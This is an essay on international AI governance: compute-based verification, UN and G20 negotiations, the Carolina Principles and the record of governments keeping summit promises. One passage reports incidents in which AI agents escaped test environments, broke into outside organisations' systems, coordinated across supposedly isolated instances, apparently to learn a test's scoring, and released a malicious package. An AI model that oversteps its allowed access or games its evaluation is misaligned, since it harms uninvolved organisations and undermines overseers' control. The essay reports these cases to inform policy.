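Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and possible to measure. Belfield argued that computing power could play the same role for AI. He estimated that by 2030 a frontier training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, which would make the site hard to hide. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A register of who owns the most advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

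Inspectors could then check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claimed would take at least 80 milliseconds longer to reply. Belfield put the extra delay at a few microseconds, which is far too low, so the method is easier than he suggested. An owner can delay a chip's answer to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than the signal's speed allows.

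Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner has tampered with 5% of the chips in a data centre, a random check of 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the owner has tampered with only 1%, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same confidence, even at a site with millions of chips.

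These methods have some limits that do not apply to uranium and one that does, which is that random checks work only at sites inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. A register that tracks each chip from the factory would help, provided that smuggling remained rare and no country outside the agreement learned to make equally good chips.

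A more serious problem is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, while the material needed for a bomb hardly changes. If better methods halved the computing power needed every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the level at which several governments began to apply extra scrutiny, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ three years later. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it affected only the largest models. A dangerous ability could then fall outside the rules within a few years and become cheap enough for many more developers. He acknowledged that his scheme would be much less persuasive if computing power stopped driving progress, or if companies learned to spread training across many small sites.

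Inspectors also can't learn much from chip counts about what a finished model can do. A trained model is a file that someone can copy or steal, and a developer could report every chip honestly and still test its models badly. Verification is therefore most promising for a limit on the size of training runs, which is the hardest kind of agreement to sustain, and least promising for a company's claim that its model is safe. The leaders who signed the September call asked for an institution to "enable verification" but did not specify which of these they meant. The Paris Call is also unclear, since the version that the Élysée published lists verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not.

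Inspectors need permission to use even a reliable method. Belfield recalled that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. Both governments and companies have secrets to protect in frontier AI. Inspections limited to a chip's location and use would reveal less than a visit to a laboratory, but nobody has yet tried them internationally.

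### Time and votes

The nuclear precedent also suggests that an AI agency would be slow to develop. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but agreed on its model for thorough inspections only in the early 1970s, a gap Belfield puts at thirteen years. He estimates that a new generation of frontier models appears every one to two years, so an AI agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would miss six to thirteen generations.

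The UN's record on AI is faster than that but still slow. Governments agreed to a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the first Dialogue that followed from it met 22 months later. The Panel was quicker, producing a brief on loss of control about seven months after it was set up. Rules on weapons seem to be taking much longer. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) repeated a newspaper report that UN members had put off discussing the regulation of AI weapons until 2028, although a single line in a regional outlet is thin evidence.

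American opposition is a bigger obstacle than the calendar. At the Security Council in September, the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The same position appears in a G20 text against new regulators. A UN body could set standards without the United States, but its inspectors could not enter the data centres where OpenAI and Anthropic train their models. The Security Council could not compel access either, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

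China's representative, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of wanting to protect a monopoly. But China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. It may object to texts drafted mainly by Western governments, or it may support international oversight more readily in speeches than in practice.

Support for the UN's role has also become more divided. In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gave the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions (42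 in Russian reports), so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the draft.

Some governments may have voted against Russia and its co-sponsors more than against the UN, but they also disagreed about the purpose of the work. The draft excluded military AI, called for wider access for developing countries, and warned against a few states or companies monopolising the technology. According to Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, Western delegations most strongly resisted the parts on sharing technology. The European Union was among those that objected, two months after the president of its Commission signed the September call. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

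## The case for putting growth and access before safety rules

The draft that divided the UN committee in November called for wider access to AI for developing countries. India and many of those countries regard unequal access as a more pressing problem than frontier risk, because they have too little computing power, too few trained engineers and few advanced models of their own. The US administration also puts safety rules second, but it is mainly concerned with growth and its own companies. Governments that hold these two views often support the same summit texts, but they can still clash because the US, which wants the lightest rules, also decides who may buy its best chips and models.

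### The American argument

Vice President Vance set out the American position in a speech in Paris in 2025. At the New Delhi summit a year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which refers to voluntary measures and national sovereignty.

The United States then used its year as G20 host to press the same case. Commerce and technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. A White House official said the United States would urge them not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, pointed out that Washington was asking other countries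 not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Three weeks later, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that each government should instead build its own expertise and institutions, and that international cooperation should concentrate on sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Part of the argument is that existing regulators already have relevant expertise. Kratsios told the ministers that they "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". An agency that approves medical devices already knows how such devices fail, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that governments should regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. Rules that officials write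 before anyone has seen the harm may target the wrong thing or protect large companies. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced criticism that the regulation they support would make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

The rest of the argument is about delay, which has real costs if a model could help doctors or engineers now. But a government may count those costs differently from the rest of the world. Suppose that four weeks of testing would cost a developer's home country 4 and all other countries together 1. Suppose also that a fault in the model would do 1,000 worth of damage, half of it abroad, and that testing catches 60% of such faults. If p is the chance that the model has the fault, the test is worth its cost

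- to the world when 0.6 × 1,000 × p > 5, or p above 0.83%;
- to the home country when 0.6 × 500 × p > 4, or p above 1.33%;
- to the other countries when 0.6 × 500 × p > 1, or p above 0.33%.

If the chance of harm is 1%, the home government would skip a test that the world as a whole should want. If it is 0.5%, the other countries would demand a test that costs more than it saves. The administration therefore has reason to suspect countries without AI companies of asking for too much caution, and they have reason to suspect Washington of too little. Which suspicion is right depends on how likely the harm is, so it matters a good deal whether Huang was right to call it hypothetical.

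### The argument from access

India built the New Delhi summit around three principles: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups prepared the meeting, and only one dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered skills, inclusion, science, resilience and efficiency, economic and social uses, and "democratising" AI resources, which meant spreading computing power, data and models more widely. A government whose schools and clinics are short of staff already loses by going without useful AI, while an accident with a frontier model may happen later.

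Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the ministers in Chapel Hill rough figures on how unevenly people use AI. The heaviest user he knew of went through hundreds of billions of tokens a month (a token is a small piece of text that a model processes), at least a million times the world average of about 100,000 per person, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026). Altman said he was quoting from memory. He compared individuals rather than countries, so the figures are only loosely relevant to India's complaint.

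People who agree that access matters disagree about what it requires. Huang told the ministers that every country needed to build its own infrastructure. Altman thought countries could rent computing power abroad, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Huang sells chips and Altman sells the use of models, so each was recommending his own product. Renting is cheaper at first, but a supplier or its government can end the service, as the United States did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. NDTV Profit expected India to argue at the leaders' summit for open-source AI and for keeping computing power and models accessible to the Global South rather than only to a few Western companies.

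Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one of the cheapest ways to get that access. Chinese companies have released several powerful ones. The United States has urged other countries not to use the cheaper Chinese models, and officials have considered restricting some for security reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *Tech CEOs, Trump administration ask G-20 to adopt pro-AI policies*. Access and safety conflict here because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In other respects they go together, since a country needs computing power and trained staff to test a model as well as to use one.

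### The Carolina Principles

The ministers in Chapel Hill adopted a joint statement and a separate set of guidelines, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The guidelines contain 24 aims in three groups, which follow a technology from the laboratory to the market. The first group covers research and includes simplifying grant applications and sharing lessons from abandoned projects. The second covers product trials. Governments would offer regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which some rules do not apply), approve pilot projects faster and buy new products to create an early market. The third group contains most of the aims on regulation.

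| Subject | What the ministers aim to do | What a stricter government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Apply each sector's own rules to new technology "where appropriate" | Keep a general AI law where sector rules do not fit |
| New law | Use it to fill gaps, without duplicating existing protections | Regulate a danger that existing law misses |
| Delay | Consider the cost of late or forgone adoption, "among other factors" | Give more weight to safety |
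| Industry | Consult companies on research priorities and bring relevant voluntary standards into early testing | Make some standards compulsory |
| Sovereignty | Develop national policies, while remaining free to join international discussions | Write stricter rules at home |

The principles apply to emerging technologies in general and never mention AI, although the ministers discussed AI by name in their joint statement. They also don't promise to avoid new regulators, so a government that found a gap in existing law could create an agency to fill it and still follow them. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard said the principles included such a promise, but this was what the White House had requested before the meeting.

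Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 nation had endorsed the text, including China and Russia, according to Business Standard. That probably means every nation present, since the ministers adopted the principles as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and the United States had excluded South Africa from that year's meetings.

Countries that care most about access also got some of what they wanted. In their joint statement, which the G20 (2026) published on the same day, the ministers took account of "different levels of development" and encouraged members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. In a third text, the AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 Research Group has put online, they promised to widen access to AI skills. The joint statement lists high-performance computing among the things a public service needs to use AI, but nobody promised to supply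 any. Lutnick said at the meeting that he saw no reason to ease the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

As of early December 2026, the United States plans to present the principles to the G20 leaders for formal adoption at President Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects delegations from 34 countries, as Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reported, but Washington has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A full leaders' declaration is far from certain because the G20's foreign ministers failed to agree on a text in October. The principles are more likely to be adopted, since ministers have already agreed on the wording.

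### Agreeing on lighter rules

The United States, Canada and China all endorsed the principles, even though the United States was in a trade war with Canada and competing with China for leadership in AI. This result counts against the claim that a summit process cannot coordinate states with divergent interests. But the states agreed on lighter rules, which is not the outcome sought by people who want such a process for the sake of safety.

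Lighter rules are also easier to agree on, because an agreement to regulate companies lightly needs no inspectors. A state that secretly regulates its own AI companies more than its neighbours do gains no lead over them, whereas a state that secretly exceeds a limit on computing power does. Regulations are also hard to keep secret for long. The main exception is a large market such as the European Union, which can impose rules on foreign companies that want to sell there.

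The agreement is also shallow, by the measure of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. No government has announced that it will repeal a law or drop a planned one because of Chapel Hill. China could endorse the principles without changing its conduct, which is a good reason not to read much into its endorsement. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. Nine days after the meeting, the Chinese portal China.com.cn claimed in a headline that the principles concealed American self-interest. On 23 September, China's ambassador to the UN asked for stronger regulatory frameworks.

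Stan thought the wording might still matter in domestic arguments, because an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech. An economics ministry that opposes a new AI regulation can point out that its government promised to rely on existing law where possible, and the ministry's opponents can quote the passage about gaps. If Britain wants stricter language during its G20 presidency in 2027, it will have to negotiate with members who have already accepted this text.

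### Whether the harms are hypothetical

The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, whose responsibilities include technology, welcomed innovation at Chapel Hill but warned in an interview afterwards that AI was creating new threats, including a recent series of attacks by rogue models. She said governments would have to coordinate closely to prepare for them. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. The G20 created that board only after the 2008 financial crisis. Mark Carney, a former chair of the board, compared the proposed AI standards forum to it at Évian in June, according to an OpenAI official in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

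The attacks Virkkunen mentioned had taken place over the previous few months. In July, OpenAI's agents got from a cybersecurity test into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

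Agents broke into real systems belonging to organisations that had not agreed to take part, and nobody had told the agents to do it, so it is hard to call this kind of harm hypothetical. The incidents are much weaker evidence about biological weapons or a permanent loss of control. A government could reasonably act on break-ins by agents and wait for more evidence on the other risks.

These incidents are also an awkward argument for compulsory testing, because they happened during tests. A rule requiring more testing before release would not have prevented them and might have caused more. Rules on how securely a company must isolate its models and how quickly it must report an escape would have been more useful. Existing law covers some of this, since breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries. But these laws usually apply only if a person intended the break-in, and in these cases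 perhaps no one did. That looks like one of the "novel considerations" for which the Carolina Principles allow new regulation.

Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the few executives at Chapel Hill who asked for common standards. LBC's *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* reported that Hassabis called on the officials to set up safety tests. Altman said that "worry is warranted" and that some things in cybersecurity would go very badly without urgent action. Neither man wanted strict rules that would limit access to AI, so both sides can quote them. Their requests are still better evidence than a general statement of concern, because their companies' products would have to pass the tests.

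### Voluntary testing

The administration can reply that it already examines dangerous models without requiring anyone to submit them. Under a voluntary arrangement, officials may get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI put its Astra model through the process. Altman told Axios that this was voluntary, "but we of course did it". The White House prefers to leave the main responsibility with companies, and later in September it got six of them to sign a self-policing accord. Huang also argued in Chapel Hill that companies should be responsible for the safety of their products.

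Officials can also adjust a voluntary process quickly when models change, which a legislature cannot do. The process is also less voluntary than it sounds, because after the June order to Anthropic, companies know what might follow if they refuse a review. The administration is evidently willing to act firmly when it sees a danger, but it objects to other governments or an international body having a say in the decision.

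Hassabis had proposed something close to this arrangement as a first step. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, he wanted an American standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Companies would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers and for attempts to get around safeguards, and update its tests every quarter. The same tests would apply to open and closed models from any country. He thought the reviews could later become compulsory and that the body could be a starting point for international agreement.

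The White House has adopted the 30 days but does not plan to publish its framework. This matters little to an American official who can read the results, but a minister in Kenya or Brazil cannot find out what the reviewers looked for or whether a model passed, even though that model could do harm in either country. Washington could meet much of this objection by publishing its test methods and sharing results with other governments, without accepting a global regulator. Kratsios already favours sharing good practice, and the network of AI safety institutes exists for that purpose.

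## Do governments keep summit promises?

All of these proposals depend on governments keeping the promises their leaders make at summits. The AI summits provide little evidence of whether they do, because the summits are too recent and most of their texts are too vague. But leaders have made economic promises at the G7 since 1975, and researchers have scored how well governments keep them for more than thirty years. By these scores, governments at least partly keep most of their promises. It is much harder to show that they would have acted differently without a summit.

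### How the scores work

The G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, both at the University of Toronto, choose a small number of promises after each summit. Their analysts then search public documents and news reports for what each member did about them before the next one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the formula that turns an average score S into a percentage:

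P = 50 × (S + 1)

Suppose four of seven members keep a promise, two partly keep it and one fails. Their scores add up to 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, so the average is 3/7, or 0.43, and the formula gives 71%, although only four of the seven, or 57%, kept the promise in full. If all seven partly kept it, the average would be 0 and the formula would give 50%. Three successes, three failures and one partial result would also give 50%.

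*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the G7 a score of 80% for keeping the promises made at its 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. It assesses the seven countries and the EU on 20 promises each, for a total of 160 scores: 106 for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure. Members therefore fully kept their promises about two-thirds of the time, which is a good record but somewhat weaker than "80%" suggests.

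| Summit | Promises made | Promises scored | Average | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Apulia, 2024 | 469 | 20 | 92% | 75% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 20 | 80% | 73% |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 174 | 13 | 70% | 27% |

Long-run compliance with summit commitments averages 78% for the G7 and 71% for the G20, according to Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) and the G20 Research Group.

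The American scores suggest that an election can lower compliance, even with promises that leaders have only just made. In December 2024, halfway through the period for the Apulia promises, the United States scored 95%. Its government changed in January, and the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) recorded a score of 75% by May. President Biden made the Rio promises two months before he left office, and a year later the United States had failed on eight of the thirteen. This fits the two-state example, in which a change of government lowered the value of future cooperation.

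### An older and stricter test

The earliest scores look much worse. *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) scored 209 economic promises from the summits of 1975 to 1989 and found an average of 0.317. Each score was the change a government achieved divided by the change it had promised, regardless of why it fell short. If a government promised to raise growth from 3% to 5%, it scored 0.5 if growth reached 4% and −0.5 if growth fell to 2%.

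In *G8 Summits and Compliance*, Kokotsis and Daniels (1999) described this result, a score of 0.317, as 32%, meaning that governments delivered roughly a third of what they had promised. The 32% is not comparable with the G7's recent 80%, because today's formula would turn 0.317 into 66%. Even 66% is too high, because a government that changed nothing scored 0 on the older scale, which today's formula would show as 50%, while the Toronto researchers give a 0 only to governments that have done part of the job. Kokotsis and Daniels therefore drew no conclusion about whether compliance had risen since the 1980s.

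Many of the older promises were also hard to keep. Two-fifths were about reducing inflation, which governments only partly control, and these scored 0.22 on average, compared with 0.67 for promises on energy. However, the ten promises to take specific policy measures, mostly on taxes and spending, did no better than promises to achieve results, so bad luck with the economy cannot explain all the failures. Von Furstenberg and Daniels thought leaders promised more than they could deliver because they were mainly trying to impress voters, who would rather see leaders try something than hear them admit they could do little.

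### Easy promises and promises about AI

The Toronto researchers choose promises that reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and that members can make measurable progress on within a year. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out slow and difficult work. They also leave most promises unexamined. Wu and Kaur scored 13 of the 174 promises from Rio, and a different 13 could have given a different average.

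Some of the chosen promises require very little. At Apulia, the leaders said they "reiterate our unwavering commitment" to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, a promise a government could hardly break unless it changed its mind. Every member scored 100%. At Kananaskis, they made a more demanding promise to produce a roadmap with minimum criteria for trading critical minerals. It scored 31%, the lowest of the twenty, and no member fully complied. Because promises vary so much in difficulty, a rising average is hard to interpret. *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit, puts average compliance with trade promises at 52% for 1975 to 2003 and 78% for 2004 to 2024, but members may have become more reliable or more cautious about what they promised.

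AI promises score even higher than most.

| Summit | What leaders promised to do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| G7, 2023 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| G20, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussion of AI governance | 100% |
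| G7, 2024 | Make AI at work inclusive | 94% |
| G7, 2025 | Keep funding AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, averaged the first four G7 scores to 92% and concluded that governments carry out at home the promises their leaders make together. The later scores hardly change the average. But no promise in the table required a government to test a frontier model or restrict what a company could build. Kirton's lists include promises closer to safety, such as the one at Apulia to deepen coordination between AI institutes on managing risk, but the researchers scored the promise about inclusion at work instead. G7 leaders have also been making fewer promises about risk. Kirton counted 21 among the 24 AI promises made in 2018, but only 8 among the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI.

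The G20's perfect score shows how little a government may have to do to count as compliant. Raina and Batra (2024) explain in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* that a verbal affirmation could count and that an action did not have to be new. Argentina's record begins with a seminar on web accessibility and AI held less than two weeks after the summit, so its organisers had presumably planned it before the leaders met. The record also includes a UN General Assembly resolution adopted by consensus, which any G20 country could claim. Under these rules, a government could probably have complied just by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration.

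Scores like these measure whether governments acted consistently with a promise, not whether the promise changed anything, and a government can score well by promising what it already plans to do. Von Furstenberg and Daniels declined to say whether the summits had caused the changes they measured or leaders had just forecast those changes well. They later compared the promises with economic forecasts from about the same time and, according to Kokotsis and Daniels, could reject the idea that the summits had neither ambition nor effect. Because they tested ambition and effect together, the result is only indirect evidence of an effect. Individual cases can reveal more about causes, because historians can find out what officials wanted before the summit.

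### The Bonn summit of 1978

The Bonn summit is one of the best-documented cases of leaders changing each other's policies. In the mid-1970s, the United States wanted Germany and Japan to spend more so that their growth would help other economies recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese did not see why careful governments should rescue spendthrift ones. They also complained that the United States imported too much oil while using price controls to keep its domestic oil cheap.

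At Bonn, the leaders exchanged promises. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised extra stimulus worth 1% of Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth in Japan, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam (1988) found in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that the governments carried out nearly the whole package. Carter acted later than he had promised, since his plan of April 1979 was to bring American prices up to world levels by October 1981. Japan's growth fell short of 7%, though Fukuda had promised only to try to reach it.

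Putnam explained the deal as a two-level game. Each leader bargains with foreign leaders and with ministries, parties and interest groups at home, and an agreement has to be acceptable to both. In each of the three countries, a powerful minority already wanted what foreigners were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's office and the economics ministry favoured a stimulus, but the finance ministry, the central bank and the junior party in the coalition opposed it. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and, in Putnam's account, let other leaders push him. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil.

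Suppose, for example, that 40% of a German government's supporters want a stimulus anyway and another 15% will accept one if Washington deals with its oil imports. A stimulus alone fails with 40% support, but the package passes with 55%. If support for freeing oil prices is split the same way in Washington, the two governments can act together but not alone. But if only 20% of those German supporters had wanted a stimulus anyway, the American concession would have raised support to just 35%. A summit can therefore help a policy that already has a strong minority behind it, but it is unlikely to create that minority.

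Putnam admitted that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the Bonn summit. But his evidence is much better than a compliance score, because people on both sides of the American argument agreed that the promise made there was central to Carter's decision. A Japanese finance ministry official put the influence on Tokyo at 70% foreign pressure and 30% domestic politics, while a trade ministry official thought it was half and half.

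The governments kept their promises, but economists have argued ever since about whether those promises were wise. Bayne and Putnam's *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* describes how leaders turned to a more austere strategy after the second oil shock. An AI summit could likewise lead governments to adopt a shared test that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

### The G20 in the financial crisis

G20 leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In London the following April, they promised to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion, as part of a package they valued at $1.1 trillion. Anyone could check these figures. By the Pittsburgh summit that September, members had pledged the extra $500 billion for the Fund. The summits probably deserve a good deal of credit, because no single government would have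 paid for the increase alone.

The summits deserve less credit for the stimulus spending. China announced a 4 trillion yuan programme days before the Washington summit, and the United States passed its $787 billion package six weeks before London. Both governments were facing a recession and had good domestic reasons to spend. Knowing that others would spend too may have helped, since part of any country's stimulus goes on imports.

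The promise to put up no new trade barriers for twelve months was harder to keep. Less than four months into that period, *Trade Protection* (2009), by Elisa Gamberoni and Richard Newfarmer of the World Bank, counted 47 measures that restricted trade. The countries responsible included 17 G20 members. Russia, for example, had raised its tariffs on used cars.

Most members broke the promise almost at once, but not very badly. The World Trade Organization later estimated that the first year's new import restrictions affected about 1% of world trade, and the tariff wars of the 1930s did not recur. The pledge and the reports on it may have helped. Binding trade rules and the many companies that relied on foreign suppliers also helped, so the pledge's own effect is difficult to isolate. Small breaches are also less dangerous in trade than they could be in AI. If 17 governments each raise a few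 tariffs, most trade continues, but one secret training run could defeat a limit on computing power.

According to Business Report (2025), a review by G20 members for the South African presidency also found that the group had been decisive in crises. But it found that the G20 had become less effective in recent years because of geopolitical tensions, a crowded agenda and weak continuity between hosts. Yet the G20 Research Group gave the 2023 summit a score of 85% for keeping its promises, well above the long-run average. A group can apparently score well on this measure while its members think it is achieving less.

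### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest security precedent for the AI summits is the series of nuclear security summits that President Barack Obama started in 2010 to keep terrorists from getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Leaders from 47 countries met in Washington that April, and later summits were held in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016).

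The leaders adopted a communiqué by consensus at each summit, with the usual weak wording. The more useful promises came from individual governments. Each could make a pledge, such as converting a reactor to safer fuel or sending its uranium abroad, and report on it at the next summit. From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". In the most ambitious one, made at The Hague, 35 countries promised to follow the IAEA's security recommendations and invite outside experts to review their arrangements. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign it at the summit, but they could not stop the others from doing so.

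Many of the pledges made at the Nuclear Security Summits had a date and a quantity. Ukraine sent away its last highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. In 2014 Japan promised to give up more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from one research site, and it had done so by the 2016 summit. At that summit, Obama said that countries had carried out three-quarters of their roughly 260 pledges and had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of nuclear material, enough for over 150 bombs.

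Outside counts support Obama's praise for his own project. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, found in 2012 that governments had completed about 80% of the national pledges from the first summit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes an index of nuclear security, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012 and 24 in 2016.

The 3.8 tonnes removed was about 0.2% of the world's nearly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material. More than four-fifths of the total was in military or other non-civilian hands and largely outside the talks at the nuclear security summits. But the organisers were trying to clear poorly guarded civilian sites, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of uranium. Some of the removals would have happened anyway, since the United States had been running and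 paying for similar work since the 1990s. The timing suggests that the summits sped up the removals; Chile, for instance, sent away its highly enriched uranium the month before the first summit.

Other disputes could still disrupt cooperation. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit, then suspended the plan after the United States imposed sanctions over its treatment of the opposition. Russia, which had the largest nuclear stockpile, missed the last summit, in 2016. It announced its decision in late 2014, months after Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea, and complained that the organisers were interfering in the work of international organisations and that participants did not have equal rights. Around the same time, it ended most of its joint work with the United States on securing Russian sites.

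Obama had not meant the Nuclear Security Summits to be permanent. At the last summit, in 2016, participants agreed on action plans for five international bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, and 40 countries set up a contact group so that officials could keep meeting. Five weeks later, a stronger version of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force after enough countries had finally ratified it, as summit participants had promised to do.

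Progress then slowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's count fell to 22 countries in 2018 and was still 22 in 2023. Its 2020 index found that improvements in security had slowed considerably, and the 2023 edition found conditions getting worse in many countries. The end of the summits is one possible cause, since leaders no longer had a meeting every two years that made them ask their officials about the subject. But governments had also already made the easiest removals, relations with Russia were poor, and many of the remaining countries had weapons or large research programmes. Governments could still keep a clear pledge without another summit to report to. Japan, for example, promised in 2016 to remove uranium from a reactor at Kyoto University and finished in 2022.

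### Which AI promises resemble the ones governments kept

The best-kept promises in these cases were specific enough to check, such as a date for oil prices, a sum for the IMF or a quantity of uranium. Specific promises can still fail, as the G7's minerals roadmap shows, but their failure is visible. Governments also did better when they wanted the same thing. They all wanted to keep terrorists from getting a bomb at the Nuclear Security Summits, but avoiding tariffs in 2009 was harder because every government had some industry that would gain from one.

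Having an ally inside each government also helped. Putnam found this at the Bonn summit, and Kokotsis and Daniels found something similar in American and Canadian promises from 1988 to 1995. On the raw scale from −1 to +1, promises on aid to Russia averaged 0.81 and those on poor countries' debt 0.73, compared with 0.34 for climate change and −0.13 for biodiversity. Finance ministries, which had regular contact with their counterparts abroad, handled aid and debt. The environmental agencies were newer and had less experience carrying out summit promises.

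Rapson and Kirton (2024) trained a model to predict which G7 and G20 promises would fail, using members' past records, patterns of ministerial meetings, economic conditions and features of the promises. They reported over 80% accuracy. This suggests that failure is partly predictable, although guessing every time that governments will comply would often be right too. The result does not show that adding a ministerial meeting would make governments more likely to keep a weak promise.

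| AI safety promise | Can outsiders check it? | Do governments want the same thing? | Ally at home | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on testing (Seoul) | Yes, through joint exercises | Mostly, since all gain from comparable tests | The AI safety institutes | The network has run joint tests |
| Support a shared scientific report (Bletchley Park) | Yes | Mostly, though the United States did not back the second edition | Institutes and science advisers | Two full editions |
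| Develop proposals for severe-risk thresholds (Seoul) | Partly, since ministers set no figure | On a definition, perhaps; much less on stopping when a model reaches it | Institutes, with little support from later hosts | No shared threshold |
| Write a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Paris Call) | Only once the signatories have written it | Among six governments, without the United States or China | Institutes in some of the countries | Not yet written |

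The testing network most resembles the promises that governments kept. The thresholds have weaker support, and their purpose is harder to achieve because a government may be willing to define a dangerous capability only until one of its own companies builds a model that has it.

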